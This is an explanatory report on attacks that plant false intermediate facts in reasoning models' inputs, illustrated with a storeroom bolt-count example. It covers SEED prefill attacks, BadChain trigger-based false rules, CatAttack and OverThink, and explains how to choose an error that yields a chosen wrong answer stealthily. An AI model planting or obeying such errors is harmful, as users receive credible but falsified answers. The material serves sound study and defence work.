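# Planting false intermediate facts in the inputs of reasoning models

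## What a planted error is and how it can reach a model

A planted error is a false statement that someone deliberately puts into a language model's input to make its answer wrong. It can be a wrong subtotal, a false equation, an invented theorem or a doctored figure. It misleads the model when the model bases later steps on it, and it does not give the model a command. Much of the research concerns false intermediate facts, which are false results, equations or claims that lie between the question and the answer and that later steps depend on.

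Some of this research started with users' accidental mistakes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, studied cases such as a student who asks for help and pastes in a flawed partial solution. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that malicious users could inject the same errors deliberately. The model receives the same text either way, so studies of accidents are relevant to attacks, though less so when an attacker chooses the false line carefully.

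### The text a model works from

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. It bases each prediction on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, any tool results, and its own output so far. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a context limit of one million tokens for several 2026 Claude models. That is enough for several long novels, and one false line in that much text is easy to miss.

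A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before its answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, they use rewards that they can verify, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. Each step the model writes becomes part of the context for the next step.

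Some services also let a developer write the opening of the model's reply, called a prefill. The model continues from it as if it had written the words itself. *Prefill Claude's response*, an older page in Anthropic's documentation, recommends prefilling to skip preambles and force a format. A developer could also prefill a line of false arithmetic.

All these kinds of text reach the model as one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the "next token". Developers can mark a passage as data, or train a model to give instructions priority, but he argues that these measures add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs,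 and a candidate hides a line in a CV ordering the model to approve it. The model may obey. A candidate could also plant an error without giving any order, by writing "nine years' experience" above a list of jobs that adds up to four.

### Errors that a model could expose, and errors that it could not

Suppose a storeroom started with 14 boxes of 36 bolts, workers have used 87 bolts, and someone asks a model how many are left. The correct working is 14 × 36 = 504, then 504 − 87 = 417. But the model's context also includes a clerk's note containing the line "14 × 36 = 494". A model that uses the note's figure subtracts correctly but gets 494 − 87 = 407, which is ten bolts too few.

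Anyone can check the false product by multiplying the two factors given in the problem. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, a 2025 test of models that take images as well as text, includes a very similar class of errors. Each question in this class starts with a correct premise, states a false intermediate condition derived from it (in one case, the wrong dimensions for an inner rectangle), and then asks something that depends on the false condition. Under the paper's method, the contradiction must lie in the reasoning and not in the original data.

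A model can catch other errors only by using knowledge from its training. Suppose the supplier lists each box as holding a quarter of a gross, and a planted line gives a gross as 136. A gross is actually 144, which the problem doesn't state, so a box holds 36 bolts. A model that follows the planted line gets 34 bolts a box, 476 in all, and an answer of 389. Detecting a wrong formula or a false theorem also takes outside knowledge. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used a language model to invent a theorem, lemma or definition that looked helpful for the problem but was completely false. The invented statement had to be in the first person, with an opening such as "I remember that", so that it would pass as part of the working.

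An attacker can also falsify an input figure. If the attacker changes the problem to read 34 bolts a box, the model computes 14 × 34 = 476 and 476 − 87 = 389. Every step is valid, but the answer is wrong. Only a source outside the context, such as the supplier's records or a count of the bolts in a box, could reveal the mistake. The 34 is not strictly an intermediate fact, since it comes at the start of the working, but an attacker who can insert a false subtotal can often change an input too. Better reasoning makes a model more likely to catch the 494 and the 136 but not the 34, so answering 389 here doesn't show a weakness in reasoning.

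These boundaries move with circumstances. If the attacker alters one document and the figure of 36 survives in another, the context contradicts itself, and a model could report the conflict even though it could not tell which figure is true. What counts as general knowledge also depends on the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, sorted a bank of roughly ten thousand false facts by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposes them. Some contradict well-known facts about the world and some are merely plausible. Others concern events before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. For events after the cutoff the model has no prior knowledge to set against the claim, so a false report about last week is in much the same position as the 34 bolts, unless the model can search for the truth.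 (Their purpose was not attack: they wanted models that accept a false fact on request, for use in safety tests.)

An attacker doesn't have to mention the answer either. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of groups of models that work together, gave a model a question with its correct answer and asked for one believable false statement that would mislead a reader without explicitly giving the answer. Only some of these statements can be checked.

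A model is sometimes right to follow a false statement. If the user writes "suppose a box held 34 bolts", then 389 is the right reply. Feng and colleagues give the example of arithmetic in base eight, where 7 + 1 = 10 is true. A premise that the user intends differs from a planted error in its purpose, which the text may not reveal.

### Who could plant an error

Four sorts of attacker are plausible, and they differ mainly in how much of the context they control.

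| Attacker | Text the attacker can change | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| A service between user and model | Everything that goes to the model, sometimes including the start of its reply, and everything that comes back | Whatever the service displays |
| The author of a document | That document only, usually without knowing the question | The answer, perhaps with a link to the document |
| Whoever controls a tool or database | The results it returns, which can vary with the query | The answer, perhaps with a record of the tool's use |
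| Someone who hands the user a question | The question, before the user submits it | The full poisoned question and the answer |

An intermediary between the user and the model has the most power to plant errors. *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers third-party platforms that pass a user's questions to a model through its API. In the paper's attack, SEED, the platform supplies flawed opening steps, the model continues from them, and the user sees both parts as a single solution.

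Peng and colleagues argue that a dishonest platform would do better to plant an early error than to replace 417 with 407 on the user's screen, because users easily spot a final answer that does not follow from the working, whereas an early error leaves a consistent solution. This seems right, but the platform could also have a second model write a whole false solution. SEED already uses a second model to write the flawed steps, so planting an error saves this attacker little work.

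The provider determines how much of the model's reply an intermediary can write. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a program that relays requests to many companies' models, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting a prefill. The Anthropic entry is out of date. Anthropic's older documentation ruled out prefills when the model's extended thinking was on, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support them. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic added a check that nothing before a block of the model's reasoning has changed. Accounts created since 31 August get an error message if they send such a block back with an altered history. The check should stop a platform from rewriting a conversation after the model has reasoned about it, but it won't detect a false line that was there from the first message. Anyone who runs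 a downloadable model on their own machines can write whatever they like at any point in the context.

Someone who writes a document has much less opportunity to plant an effective error, because they usually write before anyone has asked the model a question. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as places where attackers hide instructions for a model, and the same places can hold false statements. The line "14 × 36 = 494" is useless unless somebody later asks about exactly those boxes, while a false count of 34 bolts a box corrupts the answer to every question about stock. An attacker who cannot foresee the question therefore has reason to prefer falsified inputs, which even careful reasoning would not reveal.

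An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a database, so that it can carry out tasks with less human help. Whoever controls one of those tools may see each query as it arrives, and can return a false result to one query and true results to the rest. If a corrupt calculator returns 494, the planted error is checkable, but if a corrupt stock database returns 34, it is not.

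The last route is through the user. An attacker posts a worksheet, a prompt for others to copy, or a forum question with a "hint" in it, and the user pastes the whole thing into a chatbot. The user can read every word, but this protects them less than it might seem, because people tend to ask for help with working they cannot check.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's easiest goal is to make the model give any wrong answer. For example, a rival who wants the storeroom's system to look unreliable would be satisfied if it answered 407, 397 or nonsense.

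A thief who has taken ten bolts needs the model to answer exactly 407. If the rest of the calculation is predictable, the thief can work backwards to choose the error. Since 407 + 87 = 494, the thief plants 494 as the false product, then relies on the model to do everything else correctly. If the model follows the note but gets the subtraction wrong, the thief fails, though the rival, who needs only a wrong answer, still succeeds.

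Most attackers will also want to stay unnoticed. Peng and colleagues write the two requirements as one optimisation problem. Let *q* be the text that would normally go to the model, *R* the working it would produce and *a* its answer. The attacker looks for an altered text *q′*, leading to working *R′* and answer *a′*, that will

maximise P(*a′* | *q′*), subject to *a′* ≠ *a* and diff(*R*, *R′*) ≤ δ.

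The attacker makes a different answer as probable as possible while keeping the new working close to the old in structure and meaning. The term δ limits how much the two may differ. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer sets *a′* to that answer in advance.

Stealth also depends on whether the model's output reveals the error, which the formula leaves out by treating stealth as resemblance. The output may reveal it by pointing out the conflict or just by naming the source. Sutradhar and Roger found that an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact placed there. A suspicious user who reads a reply beginning "according to the clerk's note" knows where to look. But if the model expresses doubt only in its chain of thought, no one may ever see it. Anthropic, for example, encrypts the reasoning of several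 current Claude models, so a person inspecting a transcript cannot read it.

### How experiments measure the effect

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Researchers then plant errors in the inputs and ask again. This time the model answers 63 correctly, 60 from the original 80 and 3 that it had missed before.

Accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, has fallen from 80% to 63%. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under the attack, which here is 20 out of 80, or 25%. It counts all wrong answers alike, so measuring the thief's success would require a separate measure, the share of questions on which the model gives the wrong answer the thief chose.

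Feng and colleagues use a measure they call knowledgeable accuracy. They run the model once without false statements, keep only the questions it gets right, and then measure its accuracy on that subset with and without the false statements. The repeated run without them scores below 100% because models usually pick each token partly at random, so a question answered correctly once may be answered wrongly the next time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 98.03% on its own subset, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, scored 71.73%. Comparing single runs of that Llama model would therefore give an "attack success rate" of about 28% with no attack. Feng and colleagues avoid this by measuring losses against the repeated baseline, and they report them as percentages of that baseline, not as percentage points.

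Detection rate is the share of solutions that a judge, either a person or another model, marks as the product of an attack. It depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Peng and colleagues had 20 doctoral students in computer science spend at most ten seconds on each solution and focus on whether it was coherent rather than whether the arithmetic was right. The students flagged about 9% of the unattacked solutions, so a detection rate of 12% under those conditions would be barely above the false-alarm rate. Readers with time to redo the arithmetic might well catch more attacks. The rate also depends on which solutions are counted, and Peng and colleagues found that it was higher when they counted only the attacks that had worked.

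Some studies instead use "detection" to mean whether the model's answer mentions the inconsistency. This is separate from recovery, which means reaching the correct answer despite a planted error in the context. For example, a model can recover by recomputing 504 and answering 417 without mentioning the clerk's note, but the note remains in the context for the next question.

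## How planted errors relate to prompt injection and other input attacks

A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is carrying out a prompt injection. It is unclear from the best-known definitions whether the term also covers a candidate who writes "nine years' experience" above a list of jobs that adds up to four. The answer matters mostly for defence, because many defences against prompt injection look for instructions and would miss a planted error such as "14 × 36 = 494", which doesn't contain any.

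### What counts as prompt injection

In the narrow sense, prompt injection means putting instructions into a model's input so that the model does the attacker's task. It is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect if they arrive in a document, web page or tool result. A planted error contains no instruction, so it falls outside this definition.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy in the United States, defines prompt injection more broadly, at least in its glossary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The glossary counts an attack as prompt injection if it exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It doesn't mention instructions. Suppose the storeroom's software pastes the clerk's untrusted note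 into a trusted prompt that its developer wrote. The attack works only because the software joins the two, so the false product qualifies as prompt injection.

NIST lists PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack on systems that retrieve documents from a database and add them to the model's context, as an example of indirect prompt injection. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question of who runs Apple. Text that an attacker has added to the database leads the model to name Bill Gates instead of Tim Cook. As they describe it, the attack plants a false fact and does not require an accompanying command.

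But elsewhere in the taxonomy, NIST writes as if an injection were always an instruction. It says that attackers use data channels to inject "malicious instructions" and that a prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions. The clerk's note leaves the developer's instructions in place, and the model follows them using a wrong number. NIST's suggested protections include filtering instructions out of third-party text and telling the model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, but neither would affect the note. Its more general advice, to design applications assuming that an attack may succeed, would help against both injected instructions and planted errors.

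The taxonomy also fits some planters of errors better than others. Someone who writes a document or controls a tool has what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change material that the model will read, so their attacks are indirect prompt injections. Neither the direct nor the indirect category covers a student who pastes in a poisoned worksheet. Direct attacks require the attacker to be the system's main user, and the student is not the attacker, while NIST's entry for indirect injection excludes input that the user provides. A dishonest platform fits worst, because the definition treats a more trusted party's prompt as the target of the attack, and if the platform built the application, it is that party. NIST calls the harm in all these cases an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes a system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker.

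Security practitioners more often work from the top ten list of risks for language model applications published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". A planted error fits this definition, but so does an honest mistake. If the clerk had multiplied wrongly by accident, the note would still change the output in a way nobody intended.

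Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) paraphrases the definition of prompt injection in OWASP's new August 2026 edition as input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The clerk's note is harder to classify under that wording, because the model read the notes and used their figures, as the storeroom's developer wanted, and only the result was wrong.

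The "misinformation" category on the same OWASP list describes the result better. It covers incorrect or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent, and an answer of 407 bolts fits that definition. Infosecurity Magazine mentions hallucination (a model's own inventions), ambiguous prompts and biased data as causes, but not deliberate falsehood. The remedies for misinformation still suit planted errors well. They are to base answers on authoritative, current sources and to have the model verify claims before it acts. For prompt injection, OWASP's main advice is to assume that the model's "instruction boundary" will fail at some point and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. A false subtotal never crosses an instruction boundary, but limiting where the output goes would also contain the damage from the answer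 of 407.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists two further categories in the 2026 edition, "data and model poisoning" and "vector and embedding weaknesses", that could plausibly cover a corrupted database. Embeddings are the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store text. One planted line could therefore fall under any of four categories, depending on where the attacker put it and whether the person filing the report classifies it by cause or by effect.

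This makes incident counts hard to use. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition of its list as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is first because practitioners rank it first, but on recorded incidents alone it would not make the top ten, while misinformation is among the most frequent. OWASP attributes the low injection count to teams working hard to stop such attacks, so that few clean cases reach public databases. Neither count shows how often errors are planted, because an operator who finds that a model answered 407 will probably log an ordinary mistake unless someone checks who wrote the note.

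The wide definitions of prompt injection are useful for deciding which text to distrust, since a stranger's document is untrusted whether it contains an instruction or a calculation. The narrow definition is better for judging whether a particular detector will work, so this report uses "prompt injection" in the narrow sense below.

### Attacks that resemble planted errors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. The techniques include role-play, unusual encodings and telling the model not to refuse. NIST describes jailbreaks as direct attacks by the user, but notes that attackers can deliver the same techniques through a document. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, who gets what they asked for, whereas a planted error normally harms the user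 by producing an answer that only looks like what they asked for.

BadChain (2024) comes much closer. It targets demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt that show the model how to do a task, and adds a bad reasoning step to some of them, tied to a trigger phrase. In the storeroom example, the prompt might begin with several worked stock counts. In some of them, the question ends "on the usual terms" and the working includes an extra step, "subtract ten for breakage". A model that has picked up the pattern will see the same phrase in a real question, compute 504 − 87 = 417, and subtract ten more to get 407. The attacker has planted a false rule, while every number of boxes or bolts in the prompt is still correct. The model applies the rule only when the phrase appears, so someone who tests the system without it will keep getting 417.

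The model picks up this rule from the examples in its context, without any change to the model itself. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. This is plausible because the attack exploits a model's ability to infer a method from examples. But BadChain predates most of today's reasoning models, and a model that checks each step against the question might well notice that the question doesn't mention the breakage.

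CatAttack (2025) adds an irrelevant sentence to a problem, and the model makes more mistakes. The attack needs neither a falsehood nor a pattern. In the storeroom example, the sentence might be a remark that the shelves are green. Because the remark can be true, a model that verified every claim in its context would still be exposed. However, the attacker has no obvious way to choose the wrong answer, so the attack could serve the rival, who is happy with any mistake, but not the thief, who needs exactly 407. MATCHA (2025) perturbs single tokens, and an altered token need not contain a claim.

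Both attacks make planted-error results harder to interpret. If an irrelevant sentence can lower a model's accuracy, some of the loss in a planted-error experiment may come from the extra text rather than its falsehood. A careful experiment would therefore include a control run with a true or irrelevant line of similar length in the same place. Without that control, the best sign that the model used the planted line is which wrong answer it gives. A model that answers 407 after reading "14 × 36 = 494" has almost certainly used the line, whereas an answer of 391 could have many causes.

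Slowdown attacks make a model do more computation than an answer needs. In OverThink (2025), the attacker adds a decoy problem that takes a great deal of computation, and the model works on it as well as on the user's question. The user may still get the correct answer, but only after the model has generated a lot of useless reasoning that somebody has to pay for. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark on which reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary, even without an attacker. It also describes "nerd sniping", in which an input traps the model in an unproductive loop.

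Nerd sniping lowers performance as well as increasing computation, and Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which accuracy fell once reasoning passed a certain length. The opposite attack, "Think Less", makes a model cut its reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues, who introduced it, used prompts with 64 examples and found that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was especially prone to answer prematurely. An operator can detect that attack by watching for unusually low computation, and unusually high computation might similarly reveal a decoy. A planted error may leave no such trace, because multiplying 14 × 36 and copying 494 from a note both take very little computation.

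The table sets these attacks beside planted errors. Its last column concerns a filter that scans incoming text for instructions and removes them.

| Attack | What the attacker inserts | Where | Aim | Could a filter for instructions catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions that conflict with the developer's | The attacker's own message | The model does the attacker's task | Sometimes, but users give legitimate instructions in the same place |
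| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions | A document, web page or tool result | The same, often at the user's expense | Often, unless the attacker disguises them |
| Jailbreak | A forbidden request in a form the model will accept | Usually the attacker's own message | Output that the developer has ruled out | In part: it could spot "never refuse" more easily than an encoded request |
| BadChain | A bad reasoning step tied to a trigger | Worked examples in the prompt | A wrong answer when the trigger appears | No |
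| CatAttack | An irrelevant sentence | The question | Any wrong answer | No |
| MATCHA | Altered tokens | The question | Disrupted reasoning | No |
| OverThink | A demanding decoy problem | Outside material that the model reads | Longer and costlier reasoning | Possibly, if the decoy comes with an order to solve it |
| Planted error | A false statement | Anywhere in the context | A wrong answer, sometimes a chosen one | No |

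"Often" in the second row overstates how reliably a filter catches injections. NIST lists several ways to hide one, including text in parts of a page that people don't see, encoded commands, and a first instruction that sends the model to a second page for the rest. A planted error doesn't need to be hidden from the filter, because "14 × 36 = 494" has the same form as the true equations around it. Other checks, such as a calculator or the supplier's records, could catch it, but they have to establish what is true, which is usually much harder than recognising a command.

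### How three surveys classify error injection

Researchers who plant false steps often call the technique error injection. Of three 2025 surveys of attacks on language models, two put it under different headings and the third has no category for it in its outline. A survey is evidence that someone has proposed an attack, but not that the attack works, and its figures are second-hand.

Wang and colleagues sort attacks on reasoning models by the attacker's goal, with classes for reasoning length, answer correctness, prompt injection and jailbreaks. They put error injection under answer correctness. They define prompt injection narrowly, as malicious instructions disguised as normal input, so a planted error falls outside that class. OverThink is harder to place in this scheme, because they describe it as an indirect prompt injection but classify it under reasoning length. The only study they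 discuss under error injection is by Cui and colleagues, who altered calculation results within the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

Hu and colleagues classify error injection as a type of backdoor in their survey. Their examples include SEED, in which a platform supplies flawed opening steps, and preemptive-answer attacks, which get a model to give an answer before it reasons. They describe a backdoored model as behaving normally until a predefined trigger appears in the input. SEED fits this description badly because nobody has tampered with the model, and a false step in one problem does not affect how the model answers the next, unrelated question. They also class SEED as an "active" backdoor, which they define as one that teaches a model a flawed pattern it applies to later tasks. BadChain fits that definition, but in SEED the model only continues from the flawed steps in the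 current problem.

Xu and Parhi classify attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur, and their outline has no class for error injection. They list the most similar attacks, BadChain and PoisonedRAG, as attacks on training, though neither requires the attacker to train anything. Xu and Parhi themselves explain that PoisonedRAG's false text reaches the model when a user asks a question. They seem to have noticed the problem, because their text calls one subclass of these training attacks "inference-based", and inference is the use of a model after training. The matching row of their table, which includes BadChain, is labeled "reasoning-based".

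The surveys differ in whether they sort attacks by aim, mechanism or stage, but they don't contradict each other on any fact. A planted error is easy to place only by its aim. A developer who read just one of the surveys could choose the wrong defence. For example, the usual response to a backdoor is to inspect the training data or the model for a hidden trigger, but a planted error changes neither. The differing classifications also suggest that there was little work to classify in 2025. When a class rests on one or two studies, researchers haven't yet had to agree on its boundaries.

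### Whether reasoning is a new attack surface

Hu and colleagues call the reasoning process itself "a new attack surface". Wang and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning models give an attacker more ways to corrupt an answer because they expose their chains of thought. In security, an attack surface is usually the set of points where an attacker can get at a system, and whether reasoning adds to it depends on the attacker.

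For an attacker who writes documents, planting a false intermediate fact differs very little from earlier attacks. NIST lists what an attacker may control: the training data, the model, the queries sent to it, and the outside resources it reads. Putting a false statement in a web page requires control of an outside resource, as do indirect prompt injection and the 2024 attack PoisonedRAG. People also fed false figures to computers long before language models existed. On this view, only the content of the attack is new, so a developer who already restricts which documents the model may read has some protection against planted errors, even if the restriction wasn't designed with reasoning in mind.

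Exposing a model's chain of thought helps an attacker less than it might seem, because reading it doesn't let them change it. An attacker who can read it learns which subtotals the model computes and can prepare a better false line, but still needs a way to insert that line. Where a provider encrypts the reasoning, an attacker can't read it either.

Intermediaries that can prefill a reply and people who run a downloadable model are better placed to plant errors, because they can write part of the model's reasoning themselves. Before models produced reasoning, there was no such text to tamper with, so the attack surface has grown for these attackers. But they are a small group, and in most cases they could have changed the question or the final answer anyway.

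Researchers in 2026 studied prompt injections that imitate a model's own reasoning and found that models judge the source of a passage partly by its style. An outsider who can't write into the reasoning may therefore get some of the advantage of an insider who can, and a model might trust a false statement in the right style more than it would trust the clerk's note.

Longer reasoning seems to help against injected instructions. Wang and colleagues report an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues in which prompt injection succeeded less often as models used more computation on their answers. The same may not be true of planted errors. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to work out 14 × 36 itself, but it can also build more steps on the planted 494 before it does.

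## Why a false step can reach the final answer

A language model bases each new token on all the text before it, so a false line can become a premise for everything that follows. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which *x* is the input, *y* is the model's reply and *y*ₜ is the reply's *t*-th token:

P(*y* | *x*) = ∏ P(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*).

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input *x* and the tokens already written, *y*₍<ₜ₎. The false line "14 × 36 = 494" is part of *x* if it appears in a clerk's note in the input, and part of *y*₍<ₜ₎ if an attacker prefills it into the reply. The formula has no term for whether a line is true or who wrote it.

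Suppose the model has read the note and needs the number of bolts in the boxes. It may write "there are 494 bolts", and the natural next step is then "494 − 87 = 407". The false figure now appears in the model's own working as well as in the note. Or the model may do the multiplication itself, get 420 + 84 = 504, write that the note is wrong, and subtract 87 to get 417. The context then still contains the 494, but it also contains a reason to reject it.

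*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. An ordinary model indeed cannot delete what it has written, but it can write a correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model it tested sometimes corrected errors inserted into its reasoning, including models that nobody had advertised as trained to do this. A theory of planted errors therefore has to explain why models correct some of them and follow others.

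### The attacker's problem

Peng and colleagues adapt their general optimisation problem to SEED, in which the attacker leaves the question alone and adds opening steps to the solution. They write the normal query as *I* ‖ *D* ‖ *p*, where *I* is the instruction to solve the problem, *D* is any worked examples, *p* is the problem, and ‖ joins texts end to end. The attacker looks for steps *R*ₐₜₜ that will

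maximise P(*a′* | *I* ‖ *D* ‖ *p* ‖ *R*ₐₜₜ), subject to *a′* ≠ *a* and diff(*R*, *R*ₐₜₜ ‖ *R′*) ≤ δ.

As in the general problem, *R* and *a* are the normal working and answer, *a′* is a wrong answer, and δ limits how far the new working may differ from the old. *R′* is now only the part that the model adds, so the working compared with *R* is *R*ₐₜₜ and *R′* joined together.

In the storeroom example, *R* is "14 × 36 = 504" followed by "504 − 87 = 417". The attacker supplies "14 × 36 = 494", and the model continues with "494 − 87 = 407". Both solutions use the same operations in the same order. Peng and colleagues use σ for the attacker's share of the steps, which is 0.5 here and 0.6 in their main experiments.

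The attacker does not control *R′*, so Peng and colleagues assume that each step depends on the ones before it, which means a normal-looking opening should lead to normal-looking reasoning throughout. The assumption fails whenever the model corrects the error, because normal reasoning contains no such correction. They also don't compute the maximum, so an attacker who searched harder might do better than their results suggest.

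### A simple model of adoption and recovery

The formula below is this report's own illustration and does not come from any study. Let *a* now stand for the chance that the model adopts the planted error, *r* for the chance that it later recovers after adopting it, and *e* for its ordinary error rate. Then

P(wrong answer) = *a*(1 − *r*) + [1 − *a*(1 − *r*)]*e*.

The first term covers errors that the model adopts and never repairs, and the second covers ordinary mistakes in the remaining cases. With *a* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.05, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the attack.

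Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 76%, a relative loss of 20%, which is exactly *a*(1 − *r*). If this formula holds, the relative losses that Feng and colleagues report are estimates of this product, but they can't be used to work out *a* and *r* separately. A model that adopts 40% of errors and repairs half of them loses as much as one that adopts 20% and repairs none, though more time for checking might help the second model far less. To tell the two apart, researchers have to read the working as well as mark the answers.

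The formula leaves out several things. A false line could distract a model that never adopts it, which would raise *e*. A model could notice that 494 is wrong but replace it with 514, which is also wrong. The formula also treats adoption as a single event, while in a long task the model may read the same line many times.

### Three explanations

Feng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user's false statement as an instruction. Developers train models to do what users ask, and an equation in the user's message can look like part of the request. They found that models given no guidance behaved much like models told to follow everything in the message, but the same pattern would appear if the models failed to notice the error. If their explanation is right, explicitly telling models to correct mistakes should restore most of the lost accuracy, but in their tests it often did not. A prefill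 should also have a weaker effect, because the model reads it as its own words and not as a request.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, propose that models reuse the structure of flawed working in their context. They compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to stay close to a figure even after someone has discredited it. They attribute the reuse to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue coherent text and so to rely on what came before. If they are right, new errors should resemble the old ones in structure, and the flawed draft should still influence the model after the model judges it wrong. Cheng and colleagues found the structural resemblance in an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. Their explanation fits whole drafts better than the clerk's note, since a single equation has little structure to copy.

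A third explanation is lack of practice. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to clean problems and never specifically teaches a model to distrust its context. Simply adding corrupted problems to the training may not fix this. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt follows the planted error, they all score zero and there is nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 1% chance of recovery, a group of eight will contain a success only about 8% of the time.

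If models fail to recover because they lack practice, skill at clean problems should be a poor predictor of recovery. Li and Goyal (2025) found this in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, which tested 15 open-weight models. They interrupted each model on a problem it could solve, inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time on problems that all 15 models could solve. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time. However, the inserted text was off-topic rather than false, so a model could recover just by noticing the change of topic.

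Li and Goyal also found that reinforcement learning improved recovery even when more training on example solutions no longer did. That counts against the strongest version of the explanation, in which models get no practice at fixing mistakes. A model makes mistakes during reinforcement learning, and fixing them sometimes earns a reward. Li and colleagues accept this, describing self-correction as a by-product of such training.

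The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change to the experiment | If models treat the error as an instruction | If models copy flawed working | If models lack practice at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer orders the model to correct false statements | Large improvement | Small improvement | Small improvement |
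| The error moves from the user's message into the model's own reasoning | Weaker effect | Equal or stronger effect | Equal or stronger effect |
| Software deletes the flawed text after the model has rejected it | Little further gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Developers train the model on corrupted contexts | Gain only if it learns whose statements to doubt | Partial gain | Large gain |

### How errors accumulate

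Research on long tasks has mostly dealt with models' own mistakes, but the theory also applies to planted ones. The simplest version assumes that every step has the same chance *p* of being right, that steps are independent and that errors are never corrected. The chance of getting *t* steps right is then *pᵗ*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive from this that a model can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with a success rate of *s*. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing about 693. They offer this calculation only as intuition. Applied to planted errors, it would make *r* zero, because one adopted error would always ruin the answer.

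Other researchers have dropped the assumption that errors are independent and reached opposite results. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key decisions carry most of the risk, so reliability falls more slowly than *pᵗ* predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance on repetitive tasks such as integer addition falls more sharply than exponential decay predicts. These findings may be compatible, because nearly every step matters in a long addition, while most words in an essay do not. An attacker would want to falsify a step that matters, such as the product of 14 and 36.

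*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for an unbroken chain of reasoning, under idealised assumptions. It argues that splitting the work into segments, with resets between them, stops errors from building up. A reset would help against a planted error only if it discarded the false line. If the software carried the subtotal of 494 into the next segment, the error would remain.

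Mistakes in the context can also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then presented words one by one and asked for a running total. They rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the later updates were, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

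This result is encouraging, but it does not show that thinking repairs errors. Sinha and colleagues count an update as correct if the model makes the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. By this measure, 494 − 87 = 407 is a correct step. They also observed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that needs other figures from the clerk's note can't ignore the note in the same way.

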